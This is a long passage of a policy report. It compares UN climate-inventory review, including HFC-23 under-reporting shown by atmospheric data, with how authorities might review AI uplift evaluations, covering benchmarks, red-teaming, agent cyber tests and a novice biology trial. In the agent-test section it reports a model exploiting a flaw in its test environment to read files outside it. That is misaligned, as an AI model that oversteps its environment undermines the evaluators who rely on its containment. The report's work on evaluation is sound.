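In January 2025 the United States gave notice for the second time that it was leaving the Paris Agreement. It did not submit the annual inventory due that April. Its withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and that month the US government announced that it would also leave the Framework Convention, which requires the annual inventories.

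Nothing in the Paris rules could have forced the United States to report. Reviewers can examine only what a country submits, and they cannot estimate the emissions themselves. If the United States had remained a party and missed a mandatory Paris report, the committee could have opened a case without US consent, but it could only have written letters, offered talks and perhaps published a finding. Once the withdrawal took effect, the committee had no authority over the United States.

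The effects show up mainly in the UN's statistics. The committee counted 194 parties in July and noted with concern that the official registry still listed some targets as "active" for countries that had left the Agreement. UA.News' *UN estimates climate-plan emissions cuts at 6% by 2035* notes that the UN's 2025 estimate of what national climate plans would achieve still included the United States. By 2026 the United States had left the Agreement, and the UN had to judge collective progress without it.

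Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when staying would have been expensive, but the United States left the Paris Agreement even though it faced no penalty under it. A lenient review removes one reason for leaving, but it can't stop a government that objects to the agreement itself from withdrawing.

### What governments gained and lost

The strongest evidence in favour of the exchange is the number of countries that took part. Their reports cover 85 percent of global emissions, which could not have been achieved under Kyoto because it set no limits for most of these countries. Some countries reported voluntarily, including 28 of the 75 least developed countries and small island states by July 2026. Talley and colleagues consider the first round a solid start and the reviews constructive. Many developed countries told the secretariat that the system strengthens accountability (UNFCCC, 2025).

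Supporters can also argue that officials speak more openly when an admission can't be used against them. If an inventory compiler tells a Paris Agreement review team that nobody knows where a coal emission factor came from, the likely result is a recommendation and perhaps an offer of training. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the same admission could have led to an adjustment or helped start a compliance case.

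Critics can reply that a country may now leave an error in place indefinitely. The 722 kt in the coal example would remain uncorrected through every review, with only a recommendation to change it. Slovakia produced much better evidence once it faced adjustments, and Greece rebuilt its inventory office while it faced suspension. Both countries were also under other pressures, but a Paris review team could not have used either adjustments or suspension.

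The evidence of the committee's influence is inconclusive. C2ES credits the committee with a significant increase in the number of countries submitting targets, from 149 in July 2026 to 167 in mid-November. But governments often submit such documents late even without prompting, and the committee's letters about missing reports had much less visible effect.

Kyoto and Paris also dealt with different governments. Kyoto's penalties worked best on a country like Greece, which wanted to stay in the system and could afford to fix the problem. They could not be applied to China or India, because neither had accepted a limit on its emissions. Paris therefore gives a far more complete picture of world emissions than Kyoto did, but much less assurance that a figure is right when a government declines to correct it.

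The second round will provide better evidence, because teams will be able to see which recommendations countries have carried out. The parties must complete their first review of the rules by 2028. COP31 did not obviously bring that review forward. *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, by the head of the UN climate secretariat, Stiell (2026), lists the conference's main results, and none of them concerned expert reviews or compliance. The unadopted Antalya text would have encouraged the remaining countries to submit their first reports "as soon as possible".

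## What emissions reviews catch and what they miss

A team spends a combined four to seven months of working time reviewing one country's inventory. Researchers have tried to find out what this work achieves by tracking how much a country's figures change from report to report, and by comparing the figures with atmospheric measurements.

### The cost of a review

Pulles (2016), in *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, surveyed about 200 reviewers and secretariat officials on how much time they spent on their tasks. He had led review teams himself. Only 46 people replied, about 70 percent of them from developed countries, so the figures are approximate.

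| Working days | Centralized review | In-country review |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation by each expert, per country | 2 | 6–7 |
| Preparation by the secretariat's review officer, per country | Almost 5 | 12 |
| Review week, for each member of the team | 6, shared between three to five countries | 6 |
| Total for one country, including the final report | 83 | 150 |

From 2009 to 2014 the secretariat organised 40 to 44 reviews a year, about a fifth of them in-country. The reviews took about 4,000 working days a year, and secretariat staff worked about a quarter of those days. The total excludes the time officials in each country spent answering the reviewers' questions.

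At these rates, reviewing the 140 first reports under the Paris Agreement would take about 11,600 working days if every review were centralized and 21,000 if every review were in-country. The true figure is probably higher, because Paris teams also examine progress towards targets. Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues warned of this workload in *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* (2019), five years before the first reports were due. They calculated that if every country reported in 2024, the secretariat would need about three times as many experts as in 2017–2018, and 98 review officers instead of the roughly 25 it had at the time. They proposed paying the experts, at a cost of about $4 million a year. A backlog built up even though fewer countries reported than they had assumed.

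### How far the figures moved

Countries recalculate past years' emissions in every new report, so Pulles could compare the figures each developed country gave for 2008 in its reports from 2010 to 2014. If reviews were uncovering serious errors, some of these estimates should have changed by more than their stated uncertainty, or most should have changed in the same direction.

Outside land use, Pulles found neither pattern. Countries generally put the uncertainty of their national totals at 3 to 8 percent. Most changes in a sector's total from one report to the next were between 0.03 and 3 percent, and about as many went down as up. New estimates almost always stayed within the uncertainty range of the old ones. Pulles concluded that the changes looked like random variation, and that nobody could show the later figures were closer to the truth. He considered the review process somewhat out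 of proportion to the problem.

Pulles assumed that most recalculations were responses to review, whether by the UN teams or by a country's own checkers. He could not separate these from recalculations made because a statistics office had revised its data. His estimates for 2008 also begin with the reports of 2010, when reviewers had been at work for most of a decade, so he could not pick up any mistakes they had found in the early years.

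A change can also be an improvement even if it is smaller than the uncertainty. In the coal example, a country that had used a factor meant for an oil product would raise its estimate by 224 kt when it switched to the right one. That is less than 1 percent of a national total of 30 million tonnes and well within the usual uncertainty range, but the new figure would clearly be better.

Pulles still thought the reviews were worthwhile. He argued that they deter cheating, give governments confidence in one another's figures and have made the reports more transparent and complete. Deterrence would not appear in his data, because a compiler who avoids an error for fear of reviewers' questions leaves nothing to recalculate. To measure it, a researcher would have to find similar countries whose inventories nobody reviewed.

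Three years later, he and his co-authors (Hanle and colleagues) wrote that they had seen "material improvements" in countries' reporting as a direct result of reviews. They had reviewed inventories, worked for the secretariat or helped write the IPCC Guidelines, so they were well informed but hardly neutral. Their claim is compatible with the 2016 study, since a country can document its estimates far better without changing them much.

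To save time, Pulles proposed that teams ignore any issue that would change the national total, or the total for a main sector, by less than half or a third of that total's uncertainty. This would apply only if reviewers had already found the country's national system sound and the country had not changed it since. A case like Greece's would therefore still get full attention.

Suppose a country emits 30 million tonnes, with an uncertainty of plus or minus 5 percent, or 1,500 kt. Reviewers would ignore issues below 750 kt if their threshold were half the uncertainty, or below 500 kt if it were a third. The 224 kt coal error would fall below both limits, as would adjustments on the scale of Slovakia's, which raised that country's total by 0.8 percent. Such errors might still count if they were measured against the total for a single sector.

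Several small errors in the same direction can add up to a large one, so the proposal would need a limit on their sum, like the limit for sources that a country leaves out. Small errors also matter when a country is very close to its target, because they can change whether it appears to have met the target. Pulles acknowledged this second problem but noted that it had not arisen in the first Kyoto period.

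Pulles made an exception for land use and forestry, where the estimates changed dramatically. For the same year, 2008, Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland each reported the sector as a net source of emissions in some reports and a net sink in others. Successive review teams had accepted these figures. Pulles suspected that the IPCC's methods were underdeveloped or that experts were interpreting them differently. If the cause was real scientific uncertainty, he thought it would probably be wise to leave the sector out of the reports.

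### Following the rules and being right

A review team that accepted a forest sink one year and a forest source the next had not necessarily made a mistake, because its task was to check whether the country had followed the agreed methods. In the 2007 article *Are national greenhouse gas emissions reports scientifically valid?*, Pulles, with Swart, Bergamaschi and Raes, argued that an inventory could be good enough for the climate treaties even if scientists could find fault with it. They also argued that scientists should be careful about relying on official inventories, because the agreed methods may lag behind the latest research.

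The two standards differ especially widely for land. In a national inventory, a country counts all the CO2 that its managed land absorbs or releases, including the CO2 absorbed by the extra tree growth that higher CO2 levels cause. The global models that many climate scientists use count only the direct effects of human activity, such as felling and clearing. *Emerging reporting and verification needs under the Paris Agreement* (Perugini, Pellis and colleagues, 2021) reports a difference of 4 to 5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year worldwide between the two approaches, largely because of these definitions.

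Both totals could be correct under their own definitions. Each country also decides which of its land counts as managed. A reviewer can check that the country has applied its definition consistently, but a scientist studying how much people are changing the atmosphere might have chosen a different one.

### Different answers from the same guidelines

Countries can also follow the IPCC Guidelines in good faith and get different results. Chen and Brauch (2021), in *Comparison Between the IPCC Reporting Framework and Country Practice*, tested this on the German iron and steel industry. They calculated CO2 from its 2005–2009 fuel use with the IPCC's default emission factors (tier 1) and again with German factors (tier 2). The tier 2 result was about 5 percent higher than the tier 1 result and about 15 percent higher than the figure in Germany's own inventory, which came from a more detailed national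 method.

Part of the 15 percent difference exists because the German inventory sorts some of the industry's emissions by steel product instead of by fuel. Chen and Brauch also did not attempt a complete estimate for the industry. Their comparison therefore shows how much the choice of method can affect an estimate, but not which estimate is right.

They also found that countries state the energy content of fuels differently. Germany and Australia leave out the heat held in water vapour, while Japan and the United States include it. Including it raises the figure for coal by about 5 percent, so the 10,000 TJ in the coal example would become about 10,530 TJ. The CO2 would still be 946 kt, but the implied emission factor would fall from 94.6 to 89.9. A reviewer who compared two countries without checking this could mistake a difference in reporting for a real difference in emission factors.

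Chen and Brauch want the IPCC to write a single framework with a recommended method for each category. Defenders of the present guidelines can reply that much of the variation in methods is deliberate. German lignite contains about 10 percent more carbon than the IPCC default value, so requiring Germany to use the default would make its inventory easier to compare but less accurate. A country must also explain its choice of method and apply it consistently over time, which protects the accuracy of the trend even if the reported level of emissions is somewhat off.

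This reply is weaker when a government wants to compare two countries' totals, or when a country changes its method just as a target comes into force. The Paris rules still leave countries much of the choice between tiers, so the problem remains.

### Reported cuts of HFC-23 in China

For some gases, scientists can estimate emissions from atmospheric measurements, without national reports. HFC-23 is one of the best examples. It is mainly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of CO2 over a century. Factories can incinerate the gas instead of releasing it.

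Five stations in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania measure the concentration of the gas in air far from its sources. Scientists then use a simple model of the atmosphere to work out global emissions from these measurements.

Global HFC-23 emissions in 2023 can be roughly estimated from the gas's concentration in the atmosphere. One part per trillion throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,500 tonnes, so that year's rise of 0.97 parts per trillion required about 12,100 tonnes of emissions. The gas survives for about 228 years on average, so about 1/228 of the existing 36.8 parts per trillion, or 2,000 tonnes, also broke down that year, and new emissions had to make up for that loss. The total is about 14,100 tonnes. The full model gives 14,200 tonnes, plus or minus 700.

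In 2015 China, the largest producer of HCFC-22, began a programme to destroy HFC-23, a by-product of making it. China reported cutting its HFC-23 emissions by 45 percent in 2015, 93 percent in 2016 and 98 percent in 2017. In late 2016 India ordered its factories to destroy all their HFC-23. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) calculated that world emissions should have fallen by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017, to about 2,400 tonnes. Atmospheric measurements instead put emissions at 15,900 tonnes in 2018, then the highest on record.

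Stanley and colleagues thought China had probably missed its target, but could not rule out unreported HCFC-22 factories. They calculated that if China's cuts were real, emissions would have had to rise by 780 percent in developed countries, or by 690 percent in India, within two years to explain the gap.

*Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) used data from a station closer to the source, on the South Korean island of Jeju, to estimate that eastern China alone emitted 5,600 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023. That was less than the 8,000 tonnes emitted in 2018 but close to the 2015 level, although China had reported destroying 99.8 percent of the by-product from 2018 onwards.

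The most recent assessment is in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), written for the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that now also limits these gases. China reported national emissions of 900 tonnes to the treaty's secretariat for 2023, which is 4,700 tonnes less than the estimate for eastern China alone. The difference has the same effect on the climate as 69 million tonnes of CO2, more than Slovakia emitted in 2008. Worldwide, between 11,400 and 12,800 tonnes of emissions remain unexplained.

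Montzka and colleagues do not know what caused the unexplained emissions. Factories may have destroyed less than they reported, or there may be an unidentified source. Some of the destruction was probably real, because countries together reported preventing 23,000 tonnes of emissions in 2023, about twice the unexplained amount.

Between 1995 and 2014, reported and measured HFC-23 emissions differed by an average of only 700 tonnes a year. For part of that period, developed countries were paying for the destruction of HFC-23 in China and elsewhere through a UN scheme that verified each project. The gap opened in 2015, just after the payments stopped. The timing suggests that verification at the factory helped keep reports close to measurements, but does not prove it, because China's own programme also began in 2015.

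### Whether reviewers could have noticed

China had reported its cuts in these gases to Montreal Protocol bodies. Developing countries did not have to report the gases to the UNFCCC, so the Chinese gap was not a failure of UNFCCC expert review.

If a team had examined the figures in the usual way, it would have divided HFC-23 emissions by HCFC-22 production. Factories without an incinerator generate 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Factories that destroy it effectively should release about 0.1 tonnes. Worldwide, the reported figures work out to 0.1 to 0.3 tonnes, while the atmospheric measurements work out to 1.1.

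The reported ratio was therefore what a reviewer would expect from a successful programme. A reviewer would have asked about the sudden fall after 2014, but China could have cited its new policy. A team visiting the factories might also have compared the incinerators' operating logs with their fuel bills and repair records. Even that would not have revealed a factory missing from the records or a source that nobody knew about.

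### HFC-23 in Europe

Italy provides a fairer test of the UN reviews, because expert teams reviewed its inventory every year. Keller, Brunner and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for under-reported western European emissions of the potent greenhouse gas HFC-23*, estimated that Italy emitted 26 to 56 tonnes of the gas a year, while the national inventory listed 2.6. The Swiss research institute Empa, whose scientists had measured the gas at a mountain station on the Jungfraujoch, put the unreported amount at 270,000 to 630,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Chemistry World reported that emissions across western Europe were 60 to 140 percent higher than official figures.

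Suspicion fell on a chemical plant at Spinetta Marengo in northern Italy. According to ChemistryViews, its owner, Solvay, replied that it was investigating the difference and that the plant had an incinerator for HFC-23. If the incinerator worked less well than the compilers assumed, a reviewer checking the documents would have found nothing wrong. The gap was also easy to overlook because it was only about 0.1% of Italy's emissions. Under Pulles's proposal, reviewers would have had no reason to look at it.

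More recent estimates for other countries also differ from the official figures, and the differences go both ways:

| Area | Estimated from the air, 2023 (tonnes) | Reported (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 | 900 for all of China |
| South Korea | 230 | Less than 10 |
| Seven countries in north-western Europe | 150 | 20 (for 2022) |
| Western Japan | 100 | 10 for all of Japan |
| Australia | 25 | 55 |
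| North Korea | 10 | 8 |

The seven European countries include Germany, France and the United Kingdom, which have some of the longest experience of UN reviews. The seven appear to emit about seven times as much HFC-23 as they report, although the unreported 130 tonnes are a tiny part of their total emissions. Australia seems to have reported more than it emitted, but Montzka and colleagues give no uncertainty for that estimate, so the difference may mean little.

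### Methane and forests

Atmospheric studies have also found methane missing from inventories. Perugini and colleagues cite one that detected under-reporting in the United States and another that found a higher emission factor for Chinese coal mines than inventories use. An emission factor is especially useful to compilers because they can compare it with the official one. Researchers calculate it by dividing the emissions they infer from atmospheric measurements by the activity data.

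Reviewers' ordinary checks would catch a country using an emission factor far below the IPCC's range. But if a few badly leaking wells cause much of the methane, a factor based on typical wells will be too low for every country that uses it. Reviewers could miss this error because each country would have followed the rules and none would stand out from the others.

Reviewers should be able to find some large errors from reported figures alone. The Climate Policy Lab (2023) cites a finding that Malaysia overstated its forests' effect as a carbon sink by as much as four times in a report to the UN. A reviewer could compare the reported removals per hectare of forest with those of neighbouring countries that have similar trees. Measuring CO2 in the air would help less, because scientists can't yet distinguish the CO2 added or removed by human activity on land from the natural exchange around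 it.

### Atmospheric checks in national reports

By 2021 the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand were using atmospheric measurements to check their own inventories. The IPCC's 2019 update to its guidelines describes fully independent data as ideal for verification and recommends atmospheric measurements as a source. Countries may use the update but do not have to.

Checks of the inventory against atmospheric measurements remain the country's own responsibility. UN reviewers can read the results if the country includes them in its report. If the measurements and the inventory disagree, the compilers have to work out which is wrong. They may have left out a source, or the model of how air moved that year may contain an error.

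The measurements also give far less detail than an inventory. A station detects all the methane that reaches it, whether from cattle, landfills or gas pipes, and scientists can only sometimes identify the source from chemical traces. Countries report the fuel that a steelworks burns for energy and the fuel it uses as a raw material in different sectors, but the models can't separate the two. In a crowded region such as western Europe, it can also be hard to tell which country a gas came from, so scientists may have to check several countries together.

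Much of the world has no station suited to measuring these gases in the atmosphere. Regional estimates of HFC-23 emissions for 2023 add up to only 43 percent of the global total. Scientists have no such estimates after 2019 for the United States, Russia, India, Mexico or Argentina, all of which report generating the gas. India reported no emissions from its HCFC-22 factories in 2021 and 2022, and Adam and colleagues currently cannot check that with atmospheric measurements.

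## What an uplift finding gives a reviewer to check

Air measurements sometimes show that an emissions report is wrong, but no instrument measures uplift. Biological attacks are so rare that counting them is almost no help in judging whether AI systems make them easier. Cyberattacks are common, but it is often hard to tell how much an AI system contributed to one. A reviewer would therefore have to judge an uplift finding mainly from the tests it is based on. National authorities would probably use the same four kinds of test that developers and researchers use now, and then decide whether the combined results cross a threshold.

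| Evidence | What a report could include | What an outsider could recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer tests | The number and type of questions, the system's answers and experts' scores on the same questions | The score and its margin of error, and the grading if the reviewer may see the answers |
| Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from the system | The experts' qualifications, hours, instructions and individual ratings | The average rating and how far the experts agreed |
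| Agent tasks, in which the system attacks a simulated network | The network's design, the tools, the number of attempts and a log of each one | The success rate, and whether the logs support each success |
| Controlled trials with and without the system | How people were divided into groups, how many succeeded and dropped out, and the analysis plan | The difference between the groups and its uncertainty |
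| The threshold judgement | The wording of the threshold, the results that would cross it and the reasoning | Very little, unless the threshold is a number |

### Question-and-answer tests

A test score depends on the format of the questions. In the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity group SecureBio, AI systems have to work out what went wrong in laboratory procedures. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 had both scored 59 percent on a version in which each question has a single correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. A reviewer who saw only the first pair of scores would have concluded that the newer model was no better.

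Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give this as one reason to state exactly which version of a test was used. They compared the reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two of the researchers made separate assessments, and all three then settled the differences. They sent the results to the companies for comment. Their process was close to a UN desk review and involved no testing of AI systems.

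At least one report fully or partly met each of 16 criteria, but none met any of the other seven. The missing items included sample questions, full details of how the testers questioned the system, and a statement of what evidence would have proved the conclusion wrong. The companies published their reports before STREAM existed, and all three reviewers had helped write STREAM, so the comparison is better evidence of what information was missing than of who was at fault.

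A reviewer also needs something to compare a score with. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

Private tests are harder to judge. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 described a test of 33 unpublished questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall or planning. With so few questions, a score of 50 percent would also have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

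### Expert red-teaming

Red-teaming produces opinions, so a reviewer would need each expert's rating as well as the average. If five virologists rate a system's help on a scale of 1 to 5, five ratings of 3 have the same average as ratings of 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5. In the second case, the reviewer would want to know what the experts who gave the 4 and the 5 did differently, since an attacker might do the same.

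Testers who report a higher result may have been better at elicitation, which means getting an AI system to do the most it can in a test. A low result can mean that the system is weak, or that the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or no tools. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that readers of developers' reports may be unable to tell which. They also warn against testing only a version with its safeguards switched on, because the results will understate the danger if users later find a way around the safeguards.

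A climate reviewer who suspects that a coal emission factor is too low can compare it with the IPCC's range. Elicitation has no such range, so a reviewer could ask what the testers tried but would have trouble showing that they tried too little.

### Attacks on simulated networks

For cyberattacks, testers can run the AI system on a simulated network as an agent that plans its own steps and uses software tools. They can log every command, so the evidence can be unusually complete. A reviewer with a copy of the network and access to the AI system could repeat the test.

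The reviewer would first need to know how many attempts the agent had. If 20 percent of attempts succeed and each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or 67 percent

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that some developers' results are for five attempts. One authority's 20 percent and another's 67 percent could therefore describe equally capable systems, if the first is the success rate on a single attempt and the second is the chance of at least one success in five. Two countries can likewise report different energy figures for the same coal. A small number of attempts also makes the success rate uncertain. An agent that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

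The logs matter because an agent may succeed in a way that nobody planned. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in the test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. In a hacking test, one authority might count such a shortcut as cheating and another as evidence of skill.

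These tests show what the system can do alone. To estimate uplift, the authority would also have to find out how far people get on the same network without the system.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Controlled trials measure uplift most directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The AI systems ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks with harmless materials. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, which stood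 in for the main steps of making a virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main endpoint) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| The same, counting only people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The first two differences were not statistically significant, but the third was. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. It had more trouble with a task that involved choosing the right DNA fragments, because the AI systems often gave wrong sequences.

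A reviewer could check much of this without visiting the laboratory. They could recalculate the main result from four numbers. An independent statistician assigned the groups with random numbers from a public US government source, at times fixed in advance, so an outsider can confirm that nobody chose who went into which group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began and published their analysis plan and code, so a reviewer who also had the participants' data could rerun the whole analysis.

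The documents also show that Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one core task after the study ended and replaced the planned statistical test because so few people had finished. They made both changes before they knew which results belonged to which group, which largely removes the suspicion that they chose rules to suit the outcome. A reviewer would still ask about the funding, because some of it came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

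Other doubts concern what the trial measured. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The result shows what ordinary novices gained from the AI systems of mid-2025, and people with more practice might have gained more.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

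The main result had a P value of 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least as favourable to the AI group about 76 percent of the time. It therefore gave no evidence that AI helped, but little evidence against it either, because only nine people finished. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

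Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and sized the trial accordingly. The observed rate without AI was 6.6 percent. At that rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12 percent. The formula they used to plan the trial gives a requirement of about 350 people in each group for a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

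After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5 percent chance that AI helped at all. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) This analysis deserves less weight than a planned one, but it suggests that a very large effect is unlikely.

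An authority whose threshold was a doubling of the success rate could draw at least three true conclusions from these figures: that there was no significant uplift, that the best estimate was below the threshold, or that uplift above the threshold could not be ruled out. A government could choose the one that suited it, so an agreement would need a rule for such cases. Kyoto's reviewers used a cautious value at about the 75th percentile of the range, which here would be roughly 1.7. The result would therefore count as below the threshold, but it would fail a stricter rule that required the whole interval to lie below it.

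The same problem affects the invented trial in which 15 of 100 people succeeded with AI and 10 of 100 succeeded without it. The ratio was 1.5, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.2. Because that interval includes 2, the authority's finding that the system did not double the success rate was much less certain than it looked.

### A developer's threshold judgement

Hong and colleagues reported numbers without a verdict. AI developers have to reach a verdict before they release a system, and they usually express it in words. Anthropic, for example, judged with some uncertainty that the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5 was "limited".

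In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A system with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A system with CB-2 capabilities could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

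Anthropic reached this judgement by comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the tests, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. A reviewer could look up those weaknesses in the earlier card and check whether they appear again in the new results. But if Anthropic had misjudged Mythos 5.1, it would probably have misjudged Opus 5.5 as well. It held the earlier judgement "with some uncertainty" and had itself run most of the tests on Mythos 5.1.

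Neither threshold is a number, so a reviewer could repeat every calculation and still be unable to work out the verdict. Two competent experts might disagree about whether a weakness is serious enough to keep a system below CB-2, and no agreed text would settle the disagreement.

The wording of a threshold can also change. In his article *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, used to cover significant help to attackers in general. It now covers only a system that can substitute for scarce experts, which he calls a strictly harder test to meet. Anthropic defends the new wording by arguing that such experts are the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed CB-2, but wrote that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic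 might have reached a different verdict under the older wording, as Mowshowitz describes it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes to its policy, so a reviewer would at least know to ask about it. Inventory rules require a country that changes its method to recalculate its estimates for earlier years. A similar rule for AI would require an authority to apply both the old and new thresholds to the same results.

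A developer can also take precautions when its results are uncertain. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 drew on uplift trials, red-teaming and several question-and-answer tests. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached a level of risk that called for stricter safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards. This rule is workable, but the developer still decides what evidence is enough to rule out that level of risk.

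Outside testing fills only part of the gap. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, had access for ten working days. It studied only whether the model could speed up AI research and did not set out to check whether Anthropic had applied any of its thresholds correctly. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. In a UN review, the country can comment on a draft, but the review team decides what to change.

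### How much of a common method exists

The EU has the most developed official framework. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to Georgetown University's CSET. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four kinds of risk that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. An online wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples of suitable tests. The law firm BCLP notes that developers must send the EU's AI Office a report on these risks before putting a model on the market. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on such models on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's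 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The code also requires developers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match what likely attackers could do. The European Commission (2025) allows a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. This standard can keep up with new techniques, whereas the IPCC's 2006 guidelines stay the same until governments adopt another edition. But two AI reviewers might disagree about what was state of the art at the time of the test, while a climate reviewer can look up the required method for a coal estimate.

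STREAM is closer to the UN's common tables. It has 28 criteria in six groups and a three-page template. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can instead show it to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen the detail. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, but no governments have negotiated the text. STREAM covers the quality of the reporting but not the quality of the tests. It applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, such as question-and-answer tests, though it gives some preliminary guidance on uplift trials.

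Government institutes have also begun to test AI systems together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first pilot of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in late 2024. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a later exercise that looked at whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or posed cybersecurity risks. The EU's AI Office helped run the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

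The results show how much a test's design affects the outcome. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the two AI systems tested as agents behaved safely in about 57 and 35 percent of cases in their best languages, compared with about 99 percent in an earlier exercise based on conversations. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is only rough. In 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute ran a smaller joint evaluation of data leaks in 12 routine office tasks. They agreed on the agent's main features beforehand and examined why human and automated graders might disagree.

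This kind of work could eventually produce a shared procedure, but so far the published exercises have mostly concerned whether AI agents behave safely rather than how much they help an attacker.

| Part of the climate method | Nearest equivalent for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The four risks in the EU code, and developers' own thresholds | An agreed meaning of significant uplift |
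| Common tables | STREAM's criteria and template | Acceptance by governments, and full coverage of trials, red-teaming and cyber tests |
| Methods at three tiers | The types of test in the EU code | A rule on when a finding needs a controlled trial |
| Default values | No established equivalent | Success rates without AI on standard tasks |
| Rules for uncertainty | STREAM's request for margins of error and the number of test runs | A way to combine different tests, and a rule for results that straddle a threshold |

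Hong and colleagues say there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. This first gap affects all the others, because without an agreed definition the same result can support opposite findings.

Default values may be the hardest part to supply. The obvious one is a baseline, the share of people who complete a standard task without AI. An authority that could not afford its own control group could use the published baseline, as a country without its own laboratory tests uses the IPCC's default factor for coal. That factor has an uncertainty of about 5 percent for ordinary steam coal, but a baseline for uplift seems much harder to predict. Hong and colleagues planned for a baseline of 18.8 percent, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 percent, and the trial found 6.6 percent.

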